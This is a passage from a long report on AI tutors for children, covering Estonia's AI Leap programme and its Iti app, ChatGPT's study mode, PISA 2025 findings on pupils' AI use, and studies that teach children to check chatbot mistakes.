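Apolitical, a website for public servants, says the AI Leap programme responds to worries that chatbots built for productivity give pupils a finished answer before they have done any thinking, and that pupils with weak study skills might rely on them most and fall further behind. AI Leap's website quotes a promise by Estonia's president, Alar Karis, that the country would not use AI the most but would "use it the smartest". But Armas Riives, the programme's head of communications, told an Irish parliamentary committee that nobody knows what wise use of AI is, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*.

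The state pays half of the €4 million budget for the first year, and private partners, including the telecoms company Telia, pay the rest. OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu built the pupils' app. OpenAI and Google support teacher training.

Teachers started before pupils. From August 2025 they had free premium accounts for ChatGPT and Gemini, and they met in study circles once or twice a month to work out new ways of teaching, according to Markeviciute's *A technorealistic approach to AI literacy in Estonian schools*. The foundation trained two lead teachers in each school to run the circles. Visak's reason, according to Thian's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, is that teachers forget what they learn on one-off courses once they are back in the classroom. Pupils also had to wait for a change in the law, because Estonian schools had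 no legal basis for using AI apps in lessons until December 2025.

AI Leap began with pupils in grades 10 and 11. Upper-secondary schools have a flexible curriculum, so the team could test and change things quickly. The programme is much more cautious about younger children. Laura Kalda, its chief operations officer, told the Irish committee that it was waiting for an impact study before approaching primary schools, because it did not expect children of that age to have the necessary critical thinking skills yet. In autumn 2026 AI Leap expanded to Estonia's basic schools, which teach grades 1 to 9, but only to train their teachers. In Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), Visak says the foundation knows that pupils in these schools use AI on a massive scale.

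### Turning ChatGPT into a tutor

The app, called Iti, runs on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for schools and universities. Like GPT Tutor in the Turkish experiment, it depends heavily on its instructions. But GPT Tutor had teachers' notes on every problem, whereas Iti has to handle whatever a pupil asks.

If a pupil asks for an essay about Greek gods, the app asks what the essay is for and whether the pupil is short of time. If a pupil asks about the chemical properties of metals, it may ask what the pupil already knows, or whether they can think of a reactive metal. Estonian educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for the app's behaviour, including helping a pupil plan, prompting pupils to catch their own mistakes, asking them to explain their reasoning and suggesting ways to practise in a new setting. The team keeps testing the app against these criteria and adjusts it where it falls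 short. This testing is quicker than waiting for exam results, but an app could meet all 19 criteria and still teach very little.

The app keeps its answers short and writes in Estonian except in language lessons. It is also meant to recognise signs that a pupil is in trouble and direct them to Estonian support services. OpenAI is not allowed to train its models on the conversations, and Estonian law treats them as private correspondence, which teachers cannot read without the pupil's consent. A pupil can therefore admit to not understanding something without a teacher finding out, but a teacher can't use the chats to check whether a pupil is guessing or has got the app to do the work.

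Some of these questions sound Socratic but offer little help. "What do you already know about this topic?" is only a general nudge, the lowest of Wood's five levels of help. It is fine as an opening, but a tutor that responds to "I don't know" with another broad question breaks Wood's rule of giving more help after a failure.

### What pupils did with it

Between October and December 2025, about 900 pupils in ten schools tried the app. They said they liked being asked questions instead of getting answers, and that they trusted the app more than other chatbots. Many worried about how their existing use of AI would affect them in the long run.

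The national figures are less encouraging. By March 2026, 7,700 pupils had activated accounts, and just under half of them used the app each week. By May, according to TI-Hüpe (2026), the foundation had invited 19,674 pupils, of whom 12,417 had opened an account. Of those invited, 5,705 (29%) used the app at least once a month. They made up 46% of account holders, against a target of 60%. This monthly share was about the same as the weekly share in March. Unless the foundation counted differently, the average account holder was using the app less often by May, either because the novelty had worn off or because pupils who joined later were less keen.

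About 7,000 pupils never opened an account, so the questions cannot have put them off. Some obstacles were more mundane. In *Tehisaru* (Õpetajate Leht, 2026), a participant in the pupils' programme describes visiting five schools between February and April and interviewing 22 pupils and 11 teachers. The participant was most surprised by how much the schools differed. In some, people did not even know how to create an account or change a password.

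Pupils who used the app had mixed feelings about it. In a spring survey of 182 pupils, overall satisfaction was 3.07, well below the target of 4.2. About 20% were keen to recommend the app and nearly half were critics, which gave a score of −27.5 on the foundation's recommendation index (the share of enthusiasts minus the share of critics). One pupil praised the app for never giving an answer away and compared it to an assistant teacher. The main complaints were that it asked too many questions, that it confusingly stuck to Estonian when pupils were learning a foreign language, and that ordinary ChatGPT was better. The scores are a rough guide because so few pupils responded, but the foundation's first annual review, published in August 2026, had similar findings. According to Hallitschke and colleagues, the review found that pupils used other platforms more often than Iti, commonly complained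 about the number of questions, and switched when they were dissatisfied with a response.

TI-Hüpe interprets the first complaint as a clash between pupils who expect quick answers and a design meant to teach. That must be part of it. But pupils in the pilot said they liked the questions, so it would be worth finding out which ones annoy people. A pupil who is tired of being asked "What do you already know?" may still be willing to answer a question about the 5 in 457 ÷ 9.

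Schools also affect which chatbot pupils prefer, through the work they set. Kivi interviewed seven upper-secondary mathematics teachers for a master's thesis, and they thought pupils often used AI just to get solutions quickly. If homework counts for marks, using AI this way is sensible. By spring 2026, 71% of teachers in the foundation's survey had changed the homework they set because of AI, but only 31% had changed how they assessed pupils, up from 29% the previous autumn. An app that makes homework slower will have trouble competing with ordinary chatbots as long as teachers mark the finished work.

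Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* ("Young people want clear agreements on using AI", 2026) summarises discussions with 950 upper-secondary pupils in 18 schools. The pupils would like clearer rules, and the point they made most often was that AI cannot replace teachers and classmates.

### Expansion before results

Nobody knows yet whether the app helps pupils learn. The University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are running a randomised trial that combines standardised tests with pupils' chat logs and measures of motivation and persistence. According to OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), the research involves nearly 20,000 pupils aged 16 to 18, while the foundation puts the number at more than 9,000. According to early reports, findings were due in 2026, but the foundation now plans to publish interim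 results during the 2026/27 school year and the full results the year after.

Low use will make those results hard to interpret. If 29% of pupils use the app every month, and it raises their scores by 0.2 SD but does nothing for anyone else, the average gain among all pupils offered it would be about 0.06 SD, which is easy to miss. Because the pupils without the app will also have ordinary chatbots, the trial can show whether offering the app is better than leaving pupils to find their own chatbots, which is what a ministry needs to know, but not how pupils would do with no AI at all. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the answer, so it helps that the University of Tartu is leading the study.

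AI Leap also commissioned a risk assessment from the university's Centre for Ethics. The assessment lists 12 risks, including that the app might make assessment less reliable, weaken the relationship between teachers and pupils, or leave the state exposed if a supplier raises its prices. The experts recommend judging the programme by whether it supports deep learning and the other goals of Estonian education, which would make the number of accounts a minor measure.

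The programme is expanding anyway. For 2026/27 the foundation planned to add vocational schools and the new tenth-graders, 38,000 pupils in all, and to offer AI tools and training to up to 15,000 basic-school teachers. Vocational schools had been asking to join. They recently introduced four-year courses with many more general subjects, and pupils tend to use AI for those subjects.

The foundation also plans to make the app more flexible and fit it more closely to the Estonian curriculum. A more flexible app could hand over answers, which would make it a second ordinary chatbot, or it could ask fewer questions and give better hints. The redesigned Khanmigo, which gives more help after a mistake, is a possible model for the second approach. A closer fit to the curriculum should make this easier, because the hints can address the step a pupil is likely to have missed.

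### Do school tools arrive too late?

Hallitschke and colleagues suggest that tools like Iti are at a disadvantage before pupils open them. Under their hypothesis, which they call "protective-design pre-emption", companies release chatbots for adults first, children get used to them, and the safer tools that arrive later cannot displace them.

| Factor | How it favours ordinary chatbots | What is still unknown |
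|---|---|---|
| Late arrival | ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Khanmigo followed in March 2023, but at first only for American adults. The German school chatbot AIS.chat reached its first state in June 2025, and Iti reached pupils in January 2026. | Whether children who get a school tool first stay with it |
| Habit | In a study of high-school pupils, their attitude to AI predicted whether they meant to use it, but not whether using it became a habit. They might approve of a school tool and never switch. | Whether the costs of switching that researchers have found among other users also hold children back |
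| Access | Ordinary chatbots are free, and some sit inside WhatsApp, Snapchat or Google's search page. Khanmigo charges families, and teachers control access to AIS.chat. | How much use would rise if access were equally easy |
| Usefulness | School tools ask more questions, often cover only schoolwork and may run on older models. | Which of these differences matters most to children |
| Friends | Social influence predicts habitual use, and even parents who oppose AI in schools will pay for it once their child's friends have it. | Whether friends affect which chatbot a child chooses, or only whether the child uses one |

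The survey evidence comes mostly from the United States. When Common Sense Media asked children aged 9 to 17 which AI they used most, 40% named ChatGPT and 24% named one of Google's tools. Only 4% named an educational or school tool, although 38% had used an AI learning tool at some point.

The 4% figure shows that these tools play a small part in children's lives, but not that ordinary chatbots displaced them. Many of the children may never have had access to a good school tool. The question also covered every use of AI, and children use it for fun even more than for homework, so a mathematics tutor could work well and still be used less than a chatbot. The category also includes Gauth, an app known for solving homework problems from a photo, so the share using a tool designed to hold back answers may be even smaller.

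Hallitschke and colleagues acknowledge that no one has systematically measured the effect, and they present it as an open problem. In Estonia, Iti is free for pupils and runs on technology from the same company as ChatGPT, so neither price nor an outdated model is likely to be the main reason they prefer ChatGPT. The remaining possible explanations are habit, friends, the limits of a school tool and the questions.

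A simpler explanation is that children choose whichever tool gives them answers, regardless of which arrived first. Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, takes this view in the organization's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking*, saying that pupils understand the threat to learning but find AI "too tempting and convenient". The low use of Khanmigo in Tennessee fits this view, because habit and friends should have mattered less in supervised lessons. So do the choices of pupils in the Chinese county, most of whom did not choose the tutoring chatbots available to them.

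The two explanations have different implications for younger children. If habit is the main problem, Estonia's caution about basic schools has a drawback, because pupils will have used ordinary chatbots for years before they are offered anything else. Common Sense Media found that 14% of American 9- to 12-year-olds would ask a chatbot first for help with schoolwork, compared with 38% of 16- and 17-year-olds, the age at which Estonian pupils get Iti. If the problem is that children like answers, starting earlier would help little, and waiting for evidence of benefit is the better policy.

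Researchers could tell them apart by offering a hint-giving app to randomly chosen classes of 10-year-olds, many of whom have no settled chatbot habit yet, and checking which chatbot they use for homework at 13. The trial would take three years, and the chatbots would change in the meantime, but it would test the hypothesis much more directly than another survey of which chatbots teenagers prefer.

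### Changing the chatbots children already use

Companies could avoid the competition by building the tutor into the chatbot children already use. OpenAI did this in July 2025, when it added study mode to ChatGPT. Teachers, scientists and teaching specialists helped write the mode's instructions, which tell ChatGPT to use scaffolding, check understanding and guide practice. Google's Gemini has a similar mode called guided learning, which goes through a problem in steps and asks questions.

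These modes remove several of the five obstacles. They cost nothing extra, need no new account and come with a chatbot that a child's friends use too. But pupils have to choose them. When study mode came out, users could turn it on or off mid-conversation, so a pupil tired of its questions could stop them without leaving the app. Neither parents nor schools could lock it on. If pupils elsewhere are like the German ninth-graders, whose requests often did not match their stated wishes, fewer will use an optional mode than say they want one.

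The main evidence on study mode is OpenAI's own trial with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. OpenAI randomly assigned them to one of two versions of study mode or to ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. Sessions lasted about 40 minutes. In microeconomics, students offered study mode scored about 15% higher (69 instead of 60, for example). In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had reduced some students' time with study mode.

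The comparison is with students who had no chatbot, so it doesn't show that study mode is better than ordinary ChatGPT, which pupils can also use for homework. Contractor and Reyes also found gains among undergraduates who used AI on an unfamiliar topic, without any special mode. And college students who volunteer for a 40-minute study session are in a very different situation from a 13-year-old with a worksheet due the next day.

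OpenAI concluded from the mixed result that exam scores are too narrow a measure. The Estonian study is helping to test tools that OpenAI is developing to track how learners interact with AI over months, including whether they persist with hard problems and plan their own work. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* expresses suspicion of a company that invents a new measure to show that its product works. That suspicion is healthy, but a single exam can miss a loss of persistence, and OpenAI's tools can also include exam scores and established tests of memory and critical thinking. The danger is that people will treat thoughtful-looking chats as evidence of learning. In Turkey, GPT Tutor users' chats looked increasingly thoughtful, but the users did no better in the exam.

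Settings for minors mostly deal with other risks. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, almost three years after the chatbot's launch. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or turn off features such as voice and image generation. Initially, the teenager could undo the link, but the parent would be notified. In early 2026, OpenAI began predicting users' ages from signals such as when and how they use their accounts. If OpenAI estimates that a user is probably under 18, ChatGPT applies stricter limits on content such as graphic violence and sexual role play.

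Neither measure, as introduced, kept a 14-year-old from getting a finished essay. Parental controls also work only when the child is logged in, and ChatGPT can be used without an account. Quiet hours might backfire if they encourage a child to rush homework before the chatbot shuts off.

Chatbots could use age prediction to support learning more than they do now. A chatbot that detects a probable 13-year-old asking a probable homework question could start with a hint and give the full solution only after an attempt. It would sometimes misjudge an adult, or a child who has a good reason to want the answer, so users would need an easy way to appeal. The bigger obstacle is that a company that did this alone would lose some of its young users to a rival. Visak makes a similar point about bans, which he thinks would fail because people would switch to free models that run on a phone without an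 internet connection. Legal duties on all chatbot companies could reduce this problem for the big services but not for these offline models.

### Google in the classroom, and agents

Google's AI appears in products children already use, an advantage that neither OpenAI nor Estonia's foundation can easily match. Three-quarters of the American children in Common Sense Media's survey had used AI summaries in search results, more than had used any chatbot. Google's laptops and classroom software are also common in American schools, and the company offers Gemini to pupils through their school accounts. Of the children who used AI, 44% did so on a school computer or tablet, and the share was slightly higher among 9- to 12-year-olds. Some said adults might not realize this was possible.

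Google's products also conflict with one another. In September 2025, a month after introducing guided learning, Google tested a "homework help" button in its Chrome browser that appeared on the websites where students do their coursework. Teachers objected that it let students get quiz answers with one click, and Google paused the test. A school gains little from recommending guided learning if students' browsers offer a shortcut to the answers.

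Schools could block such a button on school devices, but 78% of the children who used AI did so on their own device. That device may also have an AI agent that can control a browser to open the school's website, read the assignment, write the answers and submit them. Study mode does not prevent this, because there is no conversation in which to ask the pupil a question.

An app that gives hints cannot be as convenient as an ordinary chatbot that gives answers, so pupils need another reason to use it, such as a short test without AI in class the next day.

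## Teaching children to check what AI tells them

Every chatbot gives some wrong answers, and often only the pupil is there to notice them. Few children in Britain question the accuracy of AI tools, according to *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), a research summary from Ofcom, the country's media regulator. Among AI users aged 13 to 17, 40% would trust a news article written by AI at least as much as one written by a person, and 43% would trust it less.

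The 40% may include teenagers who simply have a low opinion of journalists. A practical test in the same research is more informative. About half of teenagers were confident they could recognise AI-generated content, but a quarter of this group failed to identify the AI-generated image that Ofcom showed them.

Children also see AI answers without looking for them. The two kinds of AI that 8- to 17-year-olds use most often are voice assistants, which 39% use every day, and AI in search engines, such as Google's summaries, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *Safer Internet Day 2026 Exec summary* (2026). So a child who checks a chatbot's answer on Google may just be reading a second AI answer.

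### Why a polished answer is convincing

A class of American eighth-graders, aged about 13, was researching prophets for an assignment on the graphic novel *Persepolis*. According to one search result that incorporated AI, Moses had got chocolate stains out of T-shirts, and pupils wrote this down. *AI just keeps guessing* (Dangol, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) retells the story from the New York Times, where the teacher said that the pupils' acceptance of the claim was more worrying than the error.

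Earlier research that Dangol and colleagues review suggests several reasons why children accept such answers. Middle-school pupils found a wrong answer to a technical question convincing because ChatGPT had organised it clearly. Children trusted an incorrect multiplication because the steps looked logical. Plausible titles and dates also led pupils to believe in a list of scientific papers that ChatGPT had made up.

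These are sensible habits that children learn from dealing with people. A classmate who is guessing usually hesitates or stays vague, and someone who can give steps, names and dates has usually done the work. But a chatbot can sound confident and supply those details just as easily when it is wrong.

Written mistakes are also harder to see than mistakes in pictures. A child can spot a hand with six fingers at a glance, but can't tell that a date is wrong just by looking at it. A long answer takes up much of a young reader's working memory, which leaves less room to question whether it is true.

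### Puzzles that an AI got wrong

Dangol and colleagues looked for a task on which children could see an AI's mistakes without being strong readers or knowing a school subject. They built a web game, AI Puzzlers, from 12 visual puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection made to test the reasoning of AI systems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids. The player works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule colours bars by their height, with red for the shortest and blue for the tallest.

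Twenty-one children aged 6 to 11 played the game in two 90-minute sessions at a summer camp in the United States. They worked in groups of four or five, with two adults in each.

In the first session, the children solved puzzles by colouring in squares on a grid. The adults then asked them to predict whether an AI could solve the puzzles too, and whether it would need help from people. Next, the children pressed a button to have GPT-4o, then the most advanced OpenAI model available to the researchers, fill in the same grid. They could compare its answer with their own and press another button for an explanation in simple words. In the second session, they tried to help the AI by typing hints, changing the number of examples it received or switching to another model.

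Most of the children expected the AI to do well. Mara, 6, said AI "kind of knows everything". When it got an easy puzzle wrong, her group burst out laughing, and Ivy, 9, called the answer "very very wrong". Even children who could not yet read fluently saw the mistakes quickly.

The AI's explanations took more work to check. Hana, 8, pointed at an explanation and then at the grid, and said that one had nothing to do with the other. In another group, the AI wrote that it had made a teal frame by keeping the corners of a grid white. Finn, 10, thought the explanation was right and only the drawing was wrong. Noa, 11, noticed that the explanation contradicted itself, because a complete frame needs teal corners.

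Some children tested whether the AI was consistent. Juno, aged 7, kept pressing the button on one puzzle and got a different answer every time, which led Hana to the remark in the paper's title. When the AI's second attempt at a different puzzle was better than its first, Finn suggested that it was learning. His group predicted that the third attempt would be better still, but it was worse.

In the second session, a group including Ivy tried to get the AI to continue a pattern in which grey alternated with other colours. They first told it to make a pattern of grey and a different colour. They then added the word "alternating" to their hint, followed by a white background and a list of all the colours. The AI came close once but left out yellow, and after more attempts Ivy said she was done with it. Dangol and colleagues found that children explained the AI's behaviour in more sophisticated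 ways when they were trying to correct it than when they only watched it fail.

A strength of the game is that children had to attempt each puzzle before they saw the AI's answer. This gave them practice at solving the puzzles themselves and something to compare the AI's answer with. But it also made checking much easier than it is with homework, because the children already knew the right answer. The study therefore shows that children can recognise a wrong answer when they know the right one, but it doesn't show whether they would doubt a chatbot on an unfamiliar topic. Dangol and colleagues did not test whether the experience carried over to other uses of AI. The children were also used to working with researchers and speaking up in front of adults.

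Some of the children's conclusions were wrong, too. Writing for the Joan Ganz Cooney Center, Dangol describes children moving from "AI can do anything" towards asking what it is good at and what it still gets wrong. Some did, but Juno concluded that AI is stupid and only gets lucky. The comparison with the AI was not quite fair either, because the software turned each coloured grid into rows of numbers before sending it to GPT-4o. Most adults would find the puzzles harder in that form.

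### Can the exercise survive better models?

AI Puzzlers depends on an AI failing at something a 7-year-old finds easy. Dangol and colleagues noted that a newer OpenAI model, o3, did better on ARC puzzles, and models have improved a lot since. A class that gave the same 12 puzzles to one of today's best models would probably see far fewer mistakes, and might end up trusting AI more.

A teacher could keep the mistakes in the game by using an older model. The game already let children choose between several models, and Dangol and colleagues suggest adding newer ones so that children can see how AI changes. That would be a good way to teach the history of AI, but a weaker way to teach checking, because children may reasonably conclude that the problem was with the old model and that the one on their phone is fine.

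Better models also make the habit of checking harder to keep up. If a chatbot gets one homework answer in a hundred wrong and a child asks it five questions a day, the child will see a mistake about once every three weeks. A child who checked every answer would rarely find anything wrong and would probably stop, which seems reasonable. Children therefore need to learn which answers are worth checking. A suggested name for a hamster doesn't need checking, but an answer about medicine does, because a mistake could do harm, and so does a method that the next month of lessons will build on.

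A classroom exercise can use saved AI answers so that it doesn't depend on the AI making a mistake during the lesson. A teacher might hand out ten solutions to division problems, four of them wrong, without telling the class how many are wrong. One might give 457 ÷ 9 as 5 remainder 7, with tidy steps and a confident summary. The pupils would do each problem themselves before deciding whether to accept the solution. This would train them to compare an answer, an explanation and their own attempt, so the exercise would still work if every current model could do long division perfectly. Correct solutions, which AI Puzzlers seldom offered, would also give children practice in accepting an answer for good reasons.

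### AI use and science scores in PISA 2025

Researchers know far more about how often teenagers use AI than about how well they check what it tells them. The largest source is PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In 2025, pupils in more than 80 countries and economies took the test and filled in a questionnaire, which for the first time included questions about AI chatbots. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* compares their answers with their science scores.

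On average across OECD countries, 14% of pupils never or almost never used AI for any of the four kinds of schoolwork in the questionnaire, and about one in five used it almost daily. Pupils most often used it for the vaguest purpose, "to help me learn", followed by preliminary research on a new topic, drafting written assignments and summarising a text.

| Purpose | How science scores varied with use |
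|---|---|
| "To help me learn" | Weekly users scored about the same as non-users. Almost-daily users, and those who used AI twice a month or less, scored lower. |
| Preliminary research; summarising a text | Non-users scored highest. Among users, those who used AI between once a month and twice a week did better than rare users and almost-daily users. |
| Drafting written assignments | Non-users scored highest. Moderate users had less of an advantage over other users. |

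*Average patterns across OECD countries in PISA 2025.*

The OECD warns against reading these figures as cause and effect, because they may reflect which pupils take up AI and how they use it. A pupil who finds science hard has more reason to ask a chatbot to summarise the chapter, and would have scored lower anyway. The figures therefore don't establish that AI lowers scores, or that once a week is the right amount of use. The exam results from the Chinese county are better evidence of harm, since they cover the same pupils before and after they took up AI.

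Family background does not explain this result, though. Pupils who often use AI for schoolwork tend to come from better-off families than those who don't use it. Better-off pupils usually score higher, so background alone should have put the frequent users ahead.

What pupils used AI for is probably more informative than how often they used it. Non-users had the clearest lead over pupils who used AI to summarise, research or draft, tasks where it can take over most of the reading or writing. Weekly users who chose "to help me learn", which could mean having a mistake explained, did about as well as non-users. That agrees with the experiments, but a pupil who copies answers could also tick "to help me learn" in good faith.

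### Who gets lessons in judging AI output

PISA also asked pupils whether they had to assess the quality of AI-generated information in their lessons. About six in ten had, and national figures ranged from 31% to more than 80%. Of those pupils, 46% did it sometimes, about a third often and 22% very often. More pupils, about eight in ten, had to assess information found online.

Among pupils who had such lessons, those who used AI for learning at least once a week scored slightly higher in science than those who used it occasionally or not at all. This suggests that frequent use might do no harm, or might even help, if schools teach pupils to question what they read.

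However, it is a weak basis for policy. The OECD found no average association between assessing AI output in lessons and science scores among pupils in general, after accounting for their own and their schools' social background. Disadvantaged pupils are less likely to get these lessons, so part of the small advantage may come from the schools that offer them, since good schools may teach both science and AI well.

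The OECD suggests the association may also be missing because judging AI output takes both general critical reading and some understanding of how AI produces text. In addition, the question records only how often pupils had the task, not whether anyone taught them how to do it. A fortnight of lessons on tracing claims to their sources and a brief reminder to check what the chatbot says could produce the same answer. Science scores are also an indirect measure of whether a child can catch a chatbot's mistake.

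Still, unequal access to lessons matters if they turn out to work. The OECD is concerned about a new divide in which better-off pupils learn to question AI and others learn only to use it. At present, better-off pupils get more of the lessons and also use AI more often. But Ofcom's later research, reported in Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, found that 81% of British 11- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot in the past six months, so children who get no lessons are unlikely to stay away from AI for long.

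### Lessons or reminders in the product

Schools can teach children to check what AI tells them, or companies can build reminders to check into their chatbots. Unlike these reminders, lessons can help children with any chatbot they use, including new ones and those without reminders.

The first difficulty in teaching children to check what AI tells them is finding someone to teach them. In *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy*, Hossain, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 67 publications from 2023 to 2025 and found that research on generative AI literacy was concentrated in higher education, with much less on preparing schoolteachers. They propose a framework for training teachers in six areas, including technical understanding, critical evaluation and ethical reasoning. Their curriculum plan is careful but conceptual, and they leave testing it to later work.

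A greater difficulty is that knowing what to do is often not enough, because children have to remember the lesson in the evening with an assignment due. Of the German ninth-graders preparing for a mathematics exam, 70% said they wanted to use an AI tutor to check their understanding, but only 16% of all their requests were for checks. In Turkey, pupils using the ordinary chatbot seem to have copied arithmetic mistakes that many of them could have caught.

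A reminder in the product appears when the child needs it. Dangol and colleagues suggest colour-coding answers (green for high confidence, orange for doubt), putting warning icons beside questionable claims, or adding a playful prompt such as "Try testing this answer!" They did not build or test any of these.

Dangol and colleagues warn that children may take a green label to mean that an answer is always correct. A green label on a wrong answer would be worse than no label, because it would discourage children who might otherwise have checked. The researchers therefore recommend combining the labels with help in checking, such as asking the child to compare two solutions, look for a contradiction or find a counterexample. The labels also depend on how accurately the chatbot can estimate when it is likely to be wrong.

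Prompts to check an answer avoid that problem because they don't depend on identifying which answers are wrong. But children would soon ignore a prompt that appeared under every answer, as people ignore cookie notices. Occasional prompts that are specific to the task would be better. After solving 457 ÷ 9, for example, a chatbot could ask the child to multiply the answer by 9 and compare the result with 457, which takes seconds and practises a useful way to check division. Companies may hesitate to add even this, because many pupils at the American summer camp disliked an AI that admits to being unsure. Estonian pupils who tired of their school app's questions went back to ordinary chatbots.

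Prompts can also create a small dependence if a child learns to check only when prompted. The remedy, as with hints, is to phase out the prompts gradually as the child starts to check without them.

Neither AI Puzzlers nor the PISA figures show which approach works better. AI Puzzlers had no comparison group and no test afterwards, and PISA compared pupils whose schools differed in many other ways. A useful trial would assign classes at random to lessons, prompts, both or neither. Some weeks later, with the prompts switched off, every class would use the same chatbot on new material containing planted mistakes.

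Researchers would have to count both the wrong answers children accept and the right answers they reject. Suppose a chatbot gives 20 answers, five of them wrong. A child who rejects all 20 catches every mistake but also rejects 15 good answers. A child who rejects four of the wrong answers and one of the right ones is much better at judging AI, but a trial that counted only the mistakes caught would rank that child lower. Counting both errors is particularly important for exercises like AI Puzzlers, which might make children more suspicious of every answer without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

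### Checking without knowing the subject

Many teachers would object that children can't check what a chatbot tells them, because they use it when they don't know the answer. Research partly supports this objection. According to studies that Dangol and colleagues cite, children who know a lot about Pokémon or Star Wars readily notice when ChatGPT gets a detail wrong, but the same technology easily convinces children on unfamiliar subjects.

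The pupils who wrote down that Moses cleaned T-shirts presumably knew roughly how old T-shirts are, which was enough to make the sentence suspicious even if they knew nothing about prophets. But they lacked the habit of asking whether a sentence made sense before copying it. Some checks need only everyday knowledge like this, and others need a skill that is easier to learn than the subject itself.

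| Check | What the child needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the answer makes sense at all | Everyday knowledge | Any mistake that sounds plausible |
| Estimate: 450 ÷ 9 is 50, so 457 ÷ 9 cannot be about 5 | A feeling for the size of numbers | Small slips, such as 50 remainder 6 |
| Work backwards: 9 × 50 + 7 = 457 | Multiplication | A correct sum that was the wrong one for the problem |
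| Compare the explanation with the answer | Enough understanding to follow the explanation | A mistake that appears in both |
| Ask the same question again in a new chat | Nothing | A mistake that the chatbot makes every time |
| Look in a textbook or another reliable source | The ability to find and read one | Mistakes in that source |

The children used several of these checks with AI Puzzlers. Juno asked again and Noa read the explanation closely, though it helped that both had already solved the puzzle. None of the checks proves that an answer is right. Asking again, for example, is better at raising doubts than at removing them. If a chatbot gives three different dates for a battle, that is a clear warning, but if it gives the same date three times, it could be repeating the same mistake.

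Except for sums and absurd claims, the objection is largely correct. A 12-year-old who has never studied the French Revolution cannot judge whether a fluent paragraph about it gives each cause the right weight, and general advice to think critically will not change that. The pupil needs to learn some history first, because an outside source can confirm a date or a name, but a one-sided account may contain no false statement to look up.

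That makes knowledge more important for children who use AI, and it suggests an order for teaching. Children can start by quizzing a chatbot on what they know best, such as a favourite game, their own town or last term's topic, so they can notice when it states a mistake confidently. When a class starts a new topic, a teacher would do better to hand out a text that someone has already checked, and bring in the chatbot once the pupils know enough to question its answers.

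## Stories, drawings and code made with AI

When children make up a story, they can decide that a dragon is afraid of soup, with no correct answer to check against. The risk is that a child who asks AI for a dragon story and gets a finished one mainly practises asking, while the AI does the inventing. To avoid this, designers of creative tools for children of about 3 to 13 often have the AI ask questions, or offer suggestions that the child can change or refuse.

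*A pedagogically guided LLM framework for scaffolding human-AI cocreation* (2026), a proposal for group projects, points out that telling a model to ask questions does not ensure that students do the creative work or decide where it goes. For example, a chatbot might ask a child what the dragon in their story is like, accept "big" as an answer and write three pages itself. Under the proposal, teachers would first decide which creative work the students must do themselves, then give the AI rules that keep it from doing that part.

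### Dialogic reading

In dialogic reading, an adult reads a story with a child, asks questions that get the child to tell part of it, and expands on the answers. If the child says "dog sad", the adult might say that the dog is sad because it has lost its ball, and ask where the dog could look for it.

Dialogic reading can also teach mathematics. *Mathemyths* (Zhang, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week programme in which researchers read six storybooks to American children aged 3 to 5 and asked questions that used words such as "fewer". The children later did better than a comparison group on tests of mathematical language and mathematical knowledge. But the method works best with one adult per child, which few nurseries can afford.

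The education researcher Ying Xu and colleagues built the method into conversational agents, programs that talk with a child. *Dialogue with a Conversational Agent Promotes Children's Story Comprehension via Enhancing Engagement* (2022) reports one of their experiments from before generative AI. They randomly assigned 117 children aged 3 to 6 to hear a storybook from an agent or an adult, with or without questions during the story. Children who got questions understood the story better, and the agent's questions helped about as much as the adult's.

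Agents of this kind followed a script. Designers could prepare for the likely answers to a question about why the dog is sad, but not for everything a child might invent when deciding what the dog does next, such as going to the moon. Xu and colleagues called such scripted exchanges "pseudo-conversation".

### Mathemyths

Generative AI made it possible for storytelling software to work without a script. Zhang, Xu and others used GPT-4 to build Mathemyths, a storytelling partner for children aged 4 to 8 that speaks through a loudspeaker. The child chooses a main character and a setting, then takes turns with the software to continue the story. Mathemyths brings six mathematical terms into the story: add, subtract, sum, equal, half and estimate.

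| What the child does | What Mathemyths does next | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continues the story in some detail | Praises the idea, continues the story using two of the terms, explains them and asks what happens next | Lucy and Nick take an equal number of steps, so if Lucy takes five, Nick takes five |
| Gives a very short answer | Acknowledges it and asks for more | After "ask for help", it asks who could help |
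| Says "I don't know", or says nothing | Makes the question easier and suggests a direction | It suggests that Lucy and Nick count their steps, and asks how many they should count |

Getting GPT-4 to do this reliably took two months of revisions. It tended to stop following its instructions as the story went on, so the software repeated them at every turn. It also did not keep to exact limits on sentence length, but did better when told to keep the language brief and child-friendly. The software gives more help to a child who is stuck, as Wood advised, but is not designed to reduce help from one story to the next.

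In the summer of 2023, Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 35 children to make up two stories with either Mathemyths or a trained researcher. Each story took about six minutes. The children took a test of the six terms before and after, without help from the AI. The average score, out of 36 points, rose from 17.1 to 19.5 with Mathemyths and from 16.2 to 18.3 with the researcher.

The two gains are close, but a study of 35 children could easily miss a real difference. The study also had no control group of children who didn't make up stories, and the second test was almost the same as the first, so some of the gain may come from having seen the questions before. Zhang and colleagues think Mathemyths was better at teaching definitions, because only the children who used it improved significantly on those questions. This is weak evidence because they tested each group's improvement separately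 rather than the difference between the groups.

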